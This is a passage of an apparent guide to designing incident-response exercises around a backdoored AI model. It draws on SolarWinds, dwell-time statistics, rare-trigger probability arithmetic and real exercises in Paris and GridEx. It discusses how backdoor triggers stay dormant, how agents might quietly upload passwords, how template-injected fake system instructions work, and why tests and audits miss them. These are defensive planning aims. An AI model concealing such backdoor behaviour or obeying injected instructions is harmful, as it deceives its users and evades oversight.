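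All of these figures leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered. Suppose that attackers compromised 100 organisations exactly a year ago. Twenty discovered it within 30 days, another 20 discovered it later in the year, and 60 still don't know. Only 20% found out within 30 days, but among the known cases the share is 50%. The recorded median would be about 30 days, although most of the organisations have already been compromised for a year. In general, if D is the dwell time and a compromise began a days ago, the records can contain it only if D is at most a:

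$$P(D \le d \mid D \le a) = \frac{P(D \le d)}{P(D \le a)} \ge P(D \le d), \qquad d \le a$$

The denominator is the share of compromises discovered so far. The smaller it is, the more the records overstate how quickly defenders find compromises. Recorded dwell times are especially limited for a new technology, since a model that came into use in January 2026 cannot have a recorded dwell time of 400 days by December. A list of backdoored models' dwell times compiled today would almost necessarily contain only short ones.

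Some errors go the other way. Very short intrusions are probably also missing, because a client is unlikely to hire Mandiant for an infection that antivirus software removed in minutes. Starting dates are uncertain as well. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) points out that organisations that keep logs for only 90 days cannot see how a 400-day intrusion began. Nobody can correct for all this from the published figures, so it is safest to treat them as descriptions of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. The gap between those intrusions and all intrusions is probably largest for the quiet ones.

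For criminals seeking a ransom, 14 days is a reasonable starting point, and a dormant period of many months would need an explanation. Criminals have been getting faster. The median time between one group's break-in and the handover to a second group fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. For a patient state-backed attacker, 122 days is ordinary, and SolarWinds is a precedent for 296. The BRICKSTORM average suits a compromise in equipment that security tools can't inspect, and an unaudited model fits that description fairly well.

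In the invented insurer's timeline, the dwell time was 227 days counted from the compromise, or 207 counted from the insurer's first use of the model. Both figures fit an espionage scenario, but neither comes from evidence about models, so a designer who writes "based on industry dwell times" in the scenario notes would be claiming too much.

### From software updates to models

To argue that a months-long concealed phase is also realistic for a backdoored model, a designer needs five premises:

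1. One change at the provider reaches many users.
2. The altered product passes the users' acceptance checks.
3. Months go by before discovery.
4. Discovery yields indicators that show who was hit.
5. A clean version can replace the bad one.

SolarWinds met the first three conditions almost completely and the last two in part. Models meet some of these conditions more fully than software did, and others less fully.

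### Reach and acceptance

Wide reach is easy to argue for. GAO reports that nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers received a compromised update, and a provider that hosts its own model could deliver one to its customers even faster.

But reach is a poor measure of harm. SolarWinds gave a figure of up to 33,000 customers on 14 December 2020 and 18,000 a day later. By May 2021 it said the attackers had actually hacked fewer than 100. The 18,000 included customers who had downloaded the update without installing it and others whose servers had no internet access. With models, attackers may also have tampered with only one of several versions or sizes. The premise holds for exposure, but to model harm the designer has to decide separately how many organisations received the model, how many used it and how many had the backdoor activate. Players who hear only the first number on day one will be in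 much the same position as the public was in December 2020.

The SolarWinds attackers took great care to pass acceptance checks. They left the stored source code alone and made their change during the build, so a review of the stored code would have found nothing. According to CrowdStrike, the SUNSPOT malware also checked that the file it was about to replace was the expected version, because a failed build would have made developers curious, and it suppressed warnings that the added code might have caused. SolarWinds then signed the result with a valid certificate. The *SilentCall* and *Lazare, veni foras* experiments showed that a backdoored model also passes ordinary benchmarks.

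However, the same research also produced audits of model weights that would have a good chance of catching some backdoors. The premise of a long dwell time is therefore much stronger for a customer that relies on benchmarks and signatures than for a provider with an audit team. But a suspected backdoor is harder to confirm in a model than in ordinary software. Once FireEye's investigators suspected Orion, they could decompile it and read what the hidden code did. An analyst with a suspect model has no equivalent text to read, so an inspection may yield only a probability that the model contains a backdoor.

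SolarWinds's main repair would also be hard to copy for models. The company now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results, so an attacker would have to make the same change in each. To do the same, a provider would have to train a large model several times, at great expense, and small differences between runs would normally produce different weights even without tampering. The provider can more easily check that the released file is identical to the one its training run produced, but that would miss poisoned training data.

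### The long gap before discovery

The SolarWinds attack is strong evidence that wide use doesn't guarantee early discovery. The SUNBURST backdoor went to thousands of organisations, including government agencies and security companies, and sent DNS requests from many of their servers for months before it was discovered. A model backdoor sends nothing while it is dormant, so it might go undetected even longer.

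SUNBURST lasted because the attackers could see which organisations had installed it, choose a small number of them and tell the other copies to shut down. Someone who plants a model backdoor with a secret-phrase trigger has comparable control. If the trigger is an ordinary context, the attacker cannot deactivate it, and every additional customer is another chance that someone will notice. The wide reach that made SolarWinds so valuable to the attackers therefore makes a long dwell time less likely for this kind of backdoor.

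A backdoor that never activates gives players no harm to deal with, so the quietest backdoor is not necessarily the best one for a scenario. FireEye discovered the SolarWinds attack because the attackers had used their access. A designer who wants both serious harm and a long dwell time has to explain why people saw the results of the activations but did not connect them with the model. One possible explanation is that the model gave correct answers while making hidden uploads. A rare trigger alone explains only why there were few activations.

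This makes the long gap the least secure of the five premises. A model can also have a long gap, but its length depends on how often the trigger appears and how recognisable the behaviour is, and neither can be inferred from the 296 days.

### Finding out who was hit

Defenders in the SolarWinds case had something to search for almost immediately after the discovery. On 13 December FireEye published file hashes (short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents), detection rules and the attackers' internet addresses. Organisations could then look for the malicious file on their servers and for the attackers' domain in their DNS logs. SUNBURST encoded the victim's network name in its early requests, so investigators could also use other people's DNS records to work out which organisations' systems had contacted that domain. SolarWinds based its estimate of fewer than 100 hacked customers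 on a sample of such data.

With a model, a hash can show who has the file, but it cannot show where the backdoor activated.

| Question | SUNBURST | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Who received it? | The company's download records | The provider's download and account records |
| Who has it now? | Hash of the malicious file | Hash of the weights, unless someone has compressed or fine-tuned the copy |
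| Where did it become active? | DNS requests and the attackers' replies | The trigger, if investigators know it, and a search of stored inputs |
| What did it do there? | Records from the victim's network | Stored answers, commands and network records |

Investigators can list a backdoor's possible activations by searching the model's inputs for the trigger, but only if they know the trigger and the organisation has stored everything the model received. If either is missing, they may still find some activations when the hidden behaviour leaves its own traces, such as a firewall entry for an upload, but a model that slants its advice leaves no such record.

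The SolarWinds evidence had gaps too. Eckels and colleagues warned that a match in the DNS data did not prove that the attackers had gone further. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) quote a finding that six federal agencies could not collect enough data to determine what had happened on their networks. Those agencies at least had published indicators to start from. In a model scenario, players may have to tell customers, "You had the compromised model, and we don't know whether it ever did anything to you." Exercise designers should leave room for that answer, because regulators and customers will find it hard to accept.

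### Replacing the bad version

SolarWinds released a fix three days after FireEye's call. It could move that quickly in part because the attackers had not altered its stored source code, which gave the company a clean starting point. Revoking the certificate it had used to sign the affected software took longer, because the company first had to re-sign and reissue other products signed with the same certificate. On 8 March 2021, according to its *FAQ*, SolarWinds revoked the certificate, 86 days after it learned of the attack.

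A provider that hosts its model could, in principle, switch every customer to an earlier version within hours. Whether that version is clean depends on where the attacker got in. If the attacker edited the finished weights, the provider may have a clean copy from the day before. If the attacker poisoned the training data, every version trained on that data is suspect, and the provider has to find the bad material and train again. The equivalent for SolarWinds would have been malicious code in its source repository, which did not happen. Customers who fine-tuned the model would also have to repeat that work, and those with downloaded copies would have to replace them one by one.

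A clean version of a model does not undo what the old one did. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, expected removing the attackers from compromised networks to be "highly complex and challenging". Mandia said that the "kill switch" FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy used against SUNBURST stopped the malware from operating but did not remove intruders who had already got in. After a model backdoor, the remaining damage might be insecure code in a company's products, stolen passwords or months of slanted advice. An exercise that ends when the provider releases new weights would leave out the cleanup, which is the hardest part of the customers' work.

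### Real cases by late 2026

Attackers have already tampered with public models, though the known methods differ from those in the backdoor research. Downloadable models usually come with a chat template, a small program that formats the conversation before the model processes it. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reported a "plant first and arm later" campaign. The attackers hid Windows malware in an unused part of two model files, then later rewrote the templates so that the models would output a request for users to run the command that unpacks it. Both the malware and the template instructions were outside the weights.

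Another campaign in the same report is closer to the scenario here. In models uploaded under the name timdedid, the template checked the user's message for a trigger phrase and, if it found one, inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This would look much like a model backdoor to a user, but it is far simpler to investigate and fix, because anyone who opens the template can read the trigger, and replacing the template removes the problem without changing the weights.

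Düzgün scanned about 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models from these two campaigns, with 2,428 downloads in total. The number of affected people may be lower, since one person can download a model more than once. This reach is small compared with that of SolarWinds, and strangers uploaded these copies without breaking into a major provider.

Neither campaign involved trigger-conditioned weights. The models in *Sleeper Agents*, *SilentCall* and *Lazare, veni foras* had them, but researchers made those models for experiments. In its account of AI in its 2025 investigations, Mandiant describes malware that queries language models and thieves who use a victim's own AI tools to find passwords, but no backdoored shared model. Mandiant also judged that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. These sources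 don't rule out an undiscovered case, since none of them could include one.

The scenario notes can therefore cite SolarWinds for the attack on a shared supplier, the 2026 uploads for malicious models with triggers, and laboratory work for backdoors in weights. None of these sources describes a real incident that combines all three. If the sponsors insist on a closer precedent, the designer could move the trigger from the weights to the chat template. Players could then find the trigger by reading a text file, so the designer would have to explain why nobody had opened that file for seven months.

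## Calculating how long a rare trigger goes unnoticed

Exercise designers can use simple arithmetic to check whether a dwell time is plausible for a given trigger. They need only rough estimates of how often the trigger appears in ordinary use and how often someone recognises the resulting behaviour. Some scenarios that sound reasonable fail this check by a wide margin.

### Four numbers and their assumptions

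- N is the number of uses a day. One use is one input that the model processes, such as a clerk's question or one step of an agent's task.
- p is the chance that a single use contains the trigger.
- q is the chance that someone notices an activation, in the sense that it leads to discovery.
- T is the number of days since the organisation started using the model.

If every use has the same chance p of containing the trigger, whatever the other uses contain, the probability of no activation in T days is

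$$(1-p)^{NT} \approx e^{-NpT}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The backdoor activates Np times a day on average, so the mean wait for the first activation is 1/(Np) days. Staff notice only a fraction q of activations, so the mean wait for a noticed one is 1/(Npq) days.

The formula treats N, p and q as constant. If N grows as more staff adopt the model, the designer can replace NT with the total number of uses since installation. The formula also assumes that the trigger always works. That was nearly true in the main experiments of *SpecGuard* (2026), which presents a detector that monitors a model while it runs, where at most 0.3% of inputs with a trigger looked like clean ones. The version of the edited Qwen3.6-27B that worked in only 51% of triggered cases would roughly double every wait. If the backdoor also responds to inexact versions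 of its trigger, p has to include them, which shortens the wait.

### One firm and fifty firms

Suppose a firm uses a shared model 200,000 times a day, and one use in 100 million happens to contain the trigger. The sector consists of fifty firms of this size, and staff notice 2% of activations.

| Event | Average per day | Mean wait | Chance of none in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any activation at one firm | 0.002 | 500 days | 70% |
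| Any activation in the sector | 0.1 | 10 days | 1 in 66 million |
| A noticed activation in the sector | 0.002 | 500 days | 70% |
| A noticed activation at one firm | 0.00004 | 25,000 days | 99% |

It would not be unusual for a single firm to go six months without an activation. Waiting times vary widely around the mean of 500 days. One firm in ten would have its first activation within 53 days, and about one in four would wait more than 700. After 180 days without an activation, the expected further wait is still 500 days, so a long wait does not make an activation overdue.

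The trigger is practically certain to activate somewhere in the sector within six months. The designer should expect about 18 activations in that time, at about 15 of the 50 firms. A sector scenario with a chance trigger therefore needs earlier activations that went unnoticed, and the ground truth timeline should list them with dates and firms. If the backdoor is discovered on day 180, about 10 to 26 earlier activations would be plausible.

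In the bottom row, which matters for exercises with one organisation, a firm that relied on its own staff to notice an activation would wait 68 years on average. Discovery would therefore more plausibly come from another customer, the provider or an audit.

A trigger that one firm rarely sees can occur often across all users of a popular model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, the same trigger would cause ten activations daily, and somebody would notice one every five days. For the wait to be 500 days again, p would have to be 1 in 10 billion.

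The 2% is an assumption, and there is little evidence for any particular q. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) gives some indirect support for a low value. Participants wrote less secure code with an assistant than without one, yet were more likely to believe that it was secure. For an agent that does its task correctly and hides an upload, q could be close to zero among users and close to one for a command monitor. Monitoring therefore has a large effect in the scenario. If every firm ran a detector that caught nearly all activations, the sector's mean wait would drop from 500 days to about 10.

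### Checking a finished timeline

A designer who has already chosen the dates can also work backwards to estimate p. The invented insurer began using its model on 1 February and had activations on 3 June and 20 August, or two in 200 days, which is 0.01 a day. If its staff use the model 5,000 times a day, p must be around 1 in 500,000. If they use it 200,000 times a day, p must be around 1 in 20 million. The designer can then judge whether the trigger in the script could plausibly be that rare.

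If the exercise adds 49 similar firms with 200,000 uses a day each, the sector would have about 100 activations in those 200 days, and at q = 2% staff would notice about two of them. The chance that nobody noticed any before the clerk did is about 14%, so players may well ask why an insurer was the first to see it. Lowering q to 0.5% raises the chance to 61%, so the designer might make the hidden behaviour harder to spot or give the provider fewer customers.

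To estimate the expected number of noticed activations, the designer multiplies the number of uses in the concealed phase by p, the chance that a use activates the backdoor, and q, the chance that someone notices an activation. If the result is below 0.7, the backdoor is more likely than not to go unnoticed throughout the phase. If it is 3, the chance of that is only 5%, and the script needs to explain why nobody noticed.

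Guessing p is the hard part, especially for a trigger that combines two conditions, because one condition may make the other more likely. The research model, for example, slants its answers when a user both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position, and federal staff probably ask about policy more often than other people do. If each condition appeared in 1 use in 10,000 and the two were independent, p would be 1 in 100 million, and a firm with 200,000 uses a day would wait 500 days on average for the trigger. If 1 in 100 requests from federal staff concerned policy, p would be 1 in a million and the average wait would be five days.

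Imprecise triggers make long dormancy even less plausible. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoors activated accidentally on 0.1% to 1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries. At the example firm, even the lower rate would mean 200 activations a day.

### Why testing misses the trigger

A tester who runs 100,000 random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including a trigger with p = 1 in 100 million. The more awkward question is what a clean result proves. If the tester sees no activation in n prompts, the largest p that would still produce such a result 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this gives

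$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they have not yet seen it. For 100,000 clean prompts, the upper limit is 3 in 100,000. A trigger that common would activate six times a day at the example firm, so the provider's clean test is compatible with almost any scenario the designer might write. The tester would need 300 million prompts, as many as the firm sends in 1,500 days, to have a 95% chance of encountering the 1-in-100-million trigger.

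The limit of 3 in 100,000 is optimistic because it assumes that the grader recognises every activation. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit rises to 6 in 100,000. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompts in the test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, applies the rule separately to subgroups of patients. Similarly, if only 500 of the 100,000 prompts concerned insurance claims, the limit for claims work would be 0.6%. Published checks on whether a trigger occurs by chance can also be weak evidence if they use too few inputs. *BadMoE* (2025) reports that none of its triggers appeared in 2,464 ordinary inputs, which limits p only to about 1 in 800.

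Tests on real conversations solve part of the problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the opening parts of ChatGPT conversations, had a new OpenAI model write the next reply and graded those replies. Most of their forecasts of how often a misbehaviour would occur after release were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

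Sample size is still the obstacle for rare triggers. With about 700,000 samples, Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at roughly 3 in 100,000. This is higher than the rule of three alone would give, because they required ten appearances and allowed for up to ten new kinds. They also excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. An insurer's trigger would be most likely to appear in this excluded traffic.

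An audit of the weights avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on N or p. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared suspect models with their clean base model and a few harmless fine-tuned copies, and looked for words that the suspect's early layers had become unusually sensitive to. The top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it during training without weakening the backdoor, and Khilar makes no claim for models much above a billion parameters.

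Designers can account for audits by adding the audits' discovery rate, s, which makes the mean wait 1/(Npq + s). Suppose the provider audits its model about once a year, at unpredictable times, and each audit has the 73% success rate that GPT-6 Astra achieved on edited weights. Then s is about 0.002 a day, and the sector's mean wait falls from 500 days to 250.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers would like to estimate rare failures without running hundreds of millions of prompts. Jones and colleagues start from the fact that a model's answers vary, so even a query that seems harmless may have a small chance of producing a bad answer. They call this chance, written r here, the query's elicitation probability. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log r), and take the ten highest scores in the test. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, these ten points tend to lie near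 a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Extending the line to S = 1/n gives a forecast for the riskiest of n queries:

$$\psi(n) \approx -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The researchers tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power. For the misuse requests, 72% of forecasts of the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

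These forecasts covered up to three orders of magnitude, enough to span the gap between 100,000 test prompts and a 1-in-100-million trigger. The method still fails here because a strict backdoor leaves the scores of ordinary prompts almost unchanged, so a line fitted to those scores can't predict the jump when the trigger appears. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be far too low whenever the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of input. On real user prompts marked as toxic, it was too low for all eleven models tested. Fine-tuning the models improved the forecasts, but the training data included the rare inputs, and a defender who had those would already know the trigger.

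Several methods concentrate testing on inputs close to failure. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that searching for inputs that cause a rare output worked better in small models than extrapolating from the models' internal values, and both did better than plain sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports precise estimates for error rates of 0.1% to 0.01%, though even 0.01% is 10,000 times as common as the trigger in the example. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed as few as 200 evaluations because they moved step by step towards worse behaviour. That suits excessively long or repetitive answers, which come in degrees, but a backdoor with a strict trigger has no intermediate steps to follow.

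Other work deals with randomness in a model's answers rather than rare inputs. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) estimates how often a model complies with a given harmful request, using up to 30 times fewer samples than usual. The method requires a related model in which the behaviour is common, and a defender who doesn't know about the backdoor has no way to choose one. Even a 30-fold saving would only reduce 300 million prompts to 10 million. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026), a benchmark for finding examples of rare behaviour, reports that no earlier training method beat a simple baseline that starts by collecting real examples through plain sampling.

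A script can therefore include a careful pre-release forecast that put the risk close to zero, and players who rely on it will be making an understandable mistake.

### Where the model breaks

The formula covers only accidental activation. If the trigger is a secret phrase, p may be so small that nobody will ever activate the backdoor by accident. Khilar's example phrase has four tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) from a vocabulary of 49,152, which allows almost six quintillion sequences of that length. The wait then depends on the attacker, who can use the phrase next week or next year, so the designer has to justify the activation date by the attacker's aims rather than by p.

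A date trigger makes p jump from zero to nearly one in every copy that receives the date. At 200,000 uses a day, the example firm and the other 49 would each have their first activation within about a second. The dormant period is the time from installation to the chosen date. A long dwell time after that date is believable only if the behaviour is almost invisible.

The formula fits ordinary contexts best, but real uses are not independent. One employee may paste the triggering text into a template that colleagues then use all week. If activations came in batches of 20 with the same overall average, a firm would see one batch every 10,000 days on average instead of one activation every 500 days. If staff still caught 2% of activations independently, they would have about a one-in-three chance of noticing each batch. Clustering therefore makes the gaps between activations longer and each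 batch easier to notice than a single activation. Williams and colleagues also note that world events, seasons and new applications change how people use models. A trigger related to flood claims might be absent all summer and then appear at a dozen insurers in the same week.

The value of p also differs between firms. If the trigger is the name of one company's server, that company may activate the backdoor every few days while the other 49 never do, so the sector's average p describes none of them. Staff at one firm may also overlook the same behaviour every time, which would make 50 activations there much less likely to lead to discovery than one activation at each of 50 firms.

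The table uses the example's figures where a calculation is possible.

| Trigger | Plausible dwell time | Pattern of activation |
|---|---|---|
| Secret phrase | Months or years, as the attacker chooses | None by chance, then one or more targets on the attacker's date |
| Date | From compromise to the date, plus hours or days if the behaviour is visible | Every copy that receives the date, repeatedly |
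| Rare ordinary context, 1 use in 100 million | Around 500 days for the sector if staff notice 2% | One every 10 days somewhere in the sector, often in clusters |
| Common context or imprecise trigger, 1 use in 1,000 | Less than a day at one firm if staff notice 2%; months only if the behaviour is almost invisible | About 200 a day at every firm |
| Detail specific to one victim | Days to years, depending on the victim's routine and monitoring | Repeated at one firm, none elsewhere |

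## When the scenario clock starts

Once the ground truth timeline has plausible dates, the designer has to choose when in it the players start. The scenario clock tracks time in the fictional world, not in the exercise room, and starts at the date and hour when play begins. Everything earlier belongs to the concealed phase, which controllers know about and players don't. The choice of start date doesn't change earlier events, so in the insurer's timeline the attacker tampers with the model on 12 January whether play begins that day or in late August. But players who start on 27 August can no longer stop a technician from wiping the logs on 21 August.

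### Four starting points

| Start | Date at the insurer | Days until discovery | What players can practise | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 12 January | 227 | Protecting the provider's training systems, checking a release, vetting a new model | Most of the time for the response |
| Activation | 3 June | 85 | Picking out a real alert, if a monitor raises one | Prevention, and a reliable route to the rest of the script |
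| First warning | 20 August | 7 | Judging an odd answer, preserving logs, deciding whom to tell | Prevention, and part of the time for the response |
| Discovery | 27 August | 0 | Containing the damage, reconstructing the past, informing customers and regulators | Detection, and the doubt that comes before it |

An intrusion start makes sense only if the provider's staff are among the players. The insurer doesn't install the model until 1 February, so its people would have nothing to do for the first 20 days. But if the provider's team catches the intruder, no compromised model ships and the rest of the script is useless. Controllers then have to end the exercise early or overrule a good defence.

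Starting the clock at activation works better for some triggers than others. If a date trigger causes visible misbehaviour in every copy, activation, first warning and discovery may all fall within a few hours, so starting at activation has little downside. If an agent instead keeps doing its job while quietly uploading passwords, play would begin on a morning when nothing seems wrong. Players would see at most an alert from a command monitor, which in a realistic exercise would be among dozens of false ones. Many teams would close it, and controllers would then have to move the clock to August anyway.

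A first warning is a sign that someone could reasonably have followed up, and it needn't involve the model. At FireEye, it was a second phone registered to an employee's account. If the insurer's designer adds a monitor alert on 3 June, that alert becomes the first warning, and the two middle rows of the table merge. Players who start at the first warning have to follow a lead without knowing where it goes. Some groups will spend the whole morning on it and others will dismiss it in five minutes, so controllers need a way to bring both to the same point in the scenario.

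At discovery, players know that a compromise has occurred, but not when it began or how far it reached. Controllers can best predict the rest of the session from this point.

### Concealed time in the French exercise

A crisis exercise held on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris used a mixed start. The controllers' briefing, *AI & Cyber* (2025), published by France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, divides the story into three phases. In the first, a state-backed attacker breaks into an AI supplier, moves through its systems and poisons training data. The briefing places this phase in "concealed time" and the other two "during the exercise".

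The briefing gives no dates or length for the concealed period. That was good enough for an exercise in which players discussed each inject with a moderator, but a functional exercise would need both.

The moderators' script, ANSSI's *Situation Information file & guiding questions*, stamps the injects with both a scenario time and a room time. These are some of them:

| Inject | Scenario time | Room time |
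|---|---|---|
| A researcher finds a flaw in the supplier's open-source office assistant | Day 1, 10:08 | 14:40 |
| A trading company realises that the flaw affects its own assistant | Day 1, 14:20 | 14:50 |
| French, German and US agencies issue an alert | Day 2, 11:30 | 15:00 |
| Employees of the trading company receive an extortion email | Day 3, 8:00 | 15:25 |
| The supplier reports that it is investigating the flaw | Day 3, 10:30 | 15:35 |
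| The supplier identifies poisoned training data as the cause | Day 6, 13:30 | 16:40 |

Between the first and last of these injects, 123 hours and 22 minutes pass in the scenario and two hours pass in the room. The compression ratio is therefore

$$c = \frac{\text{scenario time elapsed}}{\text{room time elapsed}} = \frac{123.4 \text{ hours}}{2 \text{ hours}} \approx 62$$

The pace varied widely, at 15 to 1 between the two injects on the morning of Day 3 and 127 to 1 between the afternoon of Day 1 and the alert on Day 2. The clock moved in jumps. Players discussed one development for 10 or 15 minutes before the moderator took them to the next.

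At 62 to 1, a ten-minute discussion uses up about ten hours of scenario time. Evaluators can still record what players decide and in what order, but they can't tell how quickly players would decide in a real crisis. If a team argues for ten minutes about whether to disconnect an AI assistant, that doesn't show it would leave the assistant running overnight.

The script also contains a timing error that is easy to make with two clocks. At 16:15 room time, players receive an inject stamped 4:30 pm on Day 6, before two injects stamped 12:30 on the same day and the supplier's explanation at 1:30 pm. Somebody probably typed the wrong hour. The error hardly matters in a discussion, but players who compare log times could waste an hour on it. Designers can catch such errors by sorting the events list once by scenario time and once by room time. The two orders should match, except for backdated injects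 and planned flashbacks.

For the players, this exercise started with a warning about the wrong problem. At 14:10, twenty minutes before play, a mock television bulletin reported a critical vulnerability in a widely used AI assistant. Players spent the next two hours on that vulnerability, a data leak, an extortion attempt and, near the end, false alarms at an airport. They learned only from the last inject that someone had poisoned the supplier's training data. The briefing's schedule runs to 17:00, which left 20 minutes for the discovery that would matter most to the supplier's customers. The designers gained a long period of uncertainty but gave up nearly all of the response to a poisoned model, such as finding out who was affected and replacing the bad version.

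At 62 to 1, players in the insurer scenario who start with the intrusion would need 88 hours to reach discovery. From the June activation they would need 33 hours, and from the clerk's report on 20 August about 2.7. Only the last fits into a day. To get from January to discovery in eight hours, controllers would have to run the clock at about 680 to 1, and a clerk's working day would go by in 42 seconds. Nobody can realistically play a seven-month dwell time at a steady pace, so the designer has to skip most of it and choose which parts to keep.

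### Real-time play and Move 0 in GridEx

GridEx is a North American exercise about attacks on the electricity grid, organised by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and its information-sharing centre. Utilities respond from their own workplaces in "distributed play", which organisers divide into blocks called moves. Senior executives and officials hold a separate tabletop exercise.

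The schedule at PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, shows how a long story can fit around a clock that runs at normal speed. *2025 NERC GridEx VIII November DTS Meeting* (Figuli, 2025) lists Moves 1 to 4 on 18 and 19 November, from 8:00 to 16:00 each day, with a "pre-drill Move 0" on 10 to 14 November. PJM used the real date and time. Operators who practise emergency procedures on a simulator need as long as the procedures take, so a ratio of 62 to 1 would be useless to them. But sixteen hours of play then cover only sixteen hours of events, so anything that has to happen earlier goes into Move 0 or stays concealed.

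GridEx VI and GridEx VII also had a Move 0 in the week before play, so the practice has lasted, at least at PJM. In GridEx VII, the distributed play also later jumped ahead a week. Its executive tabletop opened with a part called "A Dormant Threat Awakens". Judging by the title, the executives joined the scenario at or near the activation, after the dormant period.

PJM's simulators ran on a third kind of time. Utilities with a simulator saved the state of their part of the grid at 6:00 on 4 September, and PJM set the temperature to that of a 77°F day for the whole drill. Operators in the mid-November drill therefore worked with a 75-day-old picture of the grid in late-summer weather. This caused no confusion as long as everyone knew about it, and PJM asked utilities to report any changes they wanted to the saved picture. The designer of an exercise on AI models could likewise freeze a list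 of the models the organisation runs, with their versions and permissions. Otherwise players will argue from this week's real systems, which may have changed since the designer wrote the scenario.

Figuli's schedule also closed the list of injects on 30 September, seven weeks before play. In a scenario about AI, the players' options can change in that time. For example, the detector in *Lazare, veni foras* came out in November 2026, so a player in an exercise that month could have proposed using it against a script written in September. An exercise that uses the real date should therefore set a cut-off date for tools.

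The 2025 edition had a new scenario involving a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). MRO's *GridEx VIII new tools more players and options for every sized utility* describes a boxed version that the organisers added for utilities with few staff. It includes shortened events lists for two brief scenarios, one physical and one cyber, and a slide deck for a tabletop exercise. NERC released its lessons from the exercise on 2 March 2026, and the American Public Power Association reports that they include improvements intended for GridEx IX in 2027.

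### The case for starting at discovery

The most practical reason for starting late, as those smaller versions suggest, is that players have little time. People who can handle a crisis are busy, and many organisations can't spare them for two days, let alone for a week of preliminaries. The players in Paris had two and a half hours. If players can't act on a compromise they don't know about, they spend the time before discovery doing their ordinary work while controllers watch. That time would be better spent on the hard decisions that follow, such as whether the insurer should switch off a model that its claims department depends on, and what it can tell customers if it doesn't know whether the backdoor ever activated in their cases.

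Starting the clock at discovery also suits sponsors who only want to test how well the organisation responds to problems. Testing detection in the same exercise makes failures hard to interpret. A group that informs the regulator late may have been slow to see the problem or slow to report it, and starting at discovery rules out the first explanation.

Financial supervisors have used similar reasoning. The European Central Bank's 2024 cyber stress test assumed that preventive measures had failed, and examined how banks would respond and recover. Under TIBER-EU, a European testing framework, hired testers attack a financial firm's live systems. They can be given a "leg-up", such as access they haven't gained themselves, so that one obstacle doesn't use up the time needed to test what lies beyond it. They get this help only if the test would otherwise stall, so the firm's defences are still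 tested first.

Another reason to start at discovery is that every group then has the same facts, which makes the groups easier to compare. In the early 1990s, the US research organisation RAND surveyed Washington's defence experts through exercises about nuclear crises. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, considered a game in which one team would play the United States and another a new nuclear power. They rejected it, partly because each game might develop differently and leave them unable to compare the participants' policies. Starting a backdoor scenario earlier has the same drawback. If one group preserves the logs on the first morning and another wipes them, the two are working on different incidents by the afternoon.

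Chance is another reason to start the clock late. If the trigger is rare, one firm might discover the backdoor in a month and an equally careful one in three years, so finding it early in an exercise is weak evidence of the players' skill. It seems fairer to fix the date of discovery in advance.

### Where the argument fails

The argument's weak premise is that players can't act before discovery. This holds from January to June, when the insurer has no sign of trouble, and mostly holds until August if nobody monitors the agent's commands. It fails from 20 to 27 August, after the clerk's report, because players don't need to know about a backdoor to save the logs before reinstalling the software. The argument therefore justifies skipping the months without warning signs, but not the last week, which takes under three hours to play even at the French pace.

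The designer also can't separate that week from the response, because the technician's mistake determines what investigators can still find on the 27th. A designer who starts at discovery can announce that the technician wiped the logs. Coping with that loss is useful practice for the players, but the mistake wasn't theirs. They may well say that their own technicians would never have made it, and the exercise gives no way to check.

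A discovery start also leaves out detection, and only earlier detection can shorten dwell time. An exercise that starts on 27 August can show how well an organisation copes with a dwell time of 227 days, but not whether it would have found the backdoor in 100. That is a large omission if the sponsor chose a dormant backdoor because of its long delay.

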